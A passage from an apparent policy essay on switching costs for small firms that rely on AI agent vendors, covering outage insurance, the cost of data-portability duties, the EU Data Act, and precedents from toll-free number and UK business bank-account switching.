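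Insurance can cover some of the income a firm loses when a supplier fails, but policies often pay only after a waiting period. With an eight-hour wait, the heating firm would have received nothing for the Claude outage of 3 September, which lasted under three hours. For the AWS outage of October 2025, cover would have started at about 11 a.m. Insurers also face the risk that many firms will claim at once. If 20,000 firms each lost $1,500 on the same day, claims would total $30 million. An insurer could respond by raising prices or capping payments for widespread outages. A cap would reduce firms' protection in the outages that leave them with the fewest alternatives.

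### Costs, and what earlier rules achieved

New duties could favour the largest vendors, because much of the cost is the same for a vendor of any size. If an export tool and its paperwork cost $100,000, a vendor with 20,000 customers pays $5 per customer and one with 200 pays $500. Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update* reports that Commission staff expected the proposed exemptions to save about €500 million on smaller providers' contracts and €1 billion on custom-made ones. But exempting small vendors takes protection away from customers of start-ups, which may have only a few months' cash. A simpler duty for small vendors, such as providing a downloadable spreadsheet of every record, would give those customers most of what they need at a much lower cost.

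A standard written too early could also lock in a poor design. Developers are still trying different ways to store an agent's memory, and a compulsory set of fields might have no place for a rule like "never quote by phone". Until a better standard exists, the law could require any common, readable format, as the Data Act does. This avoids most of the risk but leaves the new vendor with more conversion work.

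Leaving vendors to agree on standards among themselves has a poor record in cloud computing. A 2018 EU regulation encouraged voluntary codes of conduct on switching providers. The preamble to the EU's Data Act cites the limited uptake of those codes as a reason for making the rules binding.

Until May 1993, an American business had to give up its toll-free number to change phone companies. The economist Brian Viard studied AT&T's business contracts from around the time regulators made the numbers portable, and found that AT&T cut its prices on contracts that included toll-free service relative to those that did not. Customers therefore gained without having to switch companies.

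Portability can help even owners who have no time to switch. If a vendor charges every customer the same price, the risk of losing those who would leave keeps the price low for those who stay. Portability doesn't help these owners in the same way if the vendor closes, because every customer then has to move.

Even a very easy process may not persuade many owners to switch. Since 2013 a UK service that small businesses can use has moved current accounts between banks in seven working days and redirected payments sent to the old account. Yet the CMA reported in 2016 that only 4 percent of business customers changed bank in a year. Presumably some of the others stayed because they were satisfied.

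Moving an agent is harder than moving a phone number, because a number works the same way with any phone company. The bank service is still a useful model because the new bank handles most of the switch. An agent vendor that wants the heating firm's business could likewise import the records, rebuild the schedules and redirect the enquiries, leaving the office manager to check the results.
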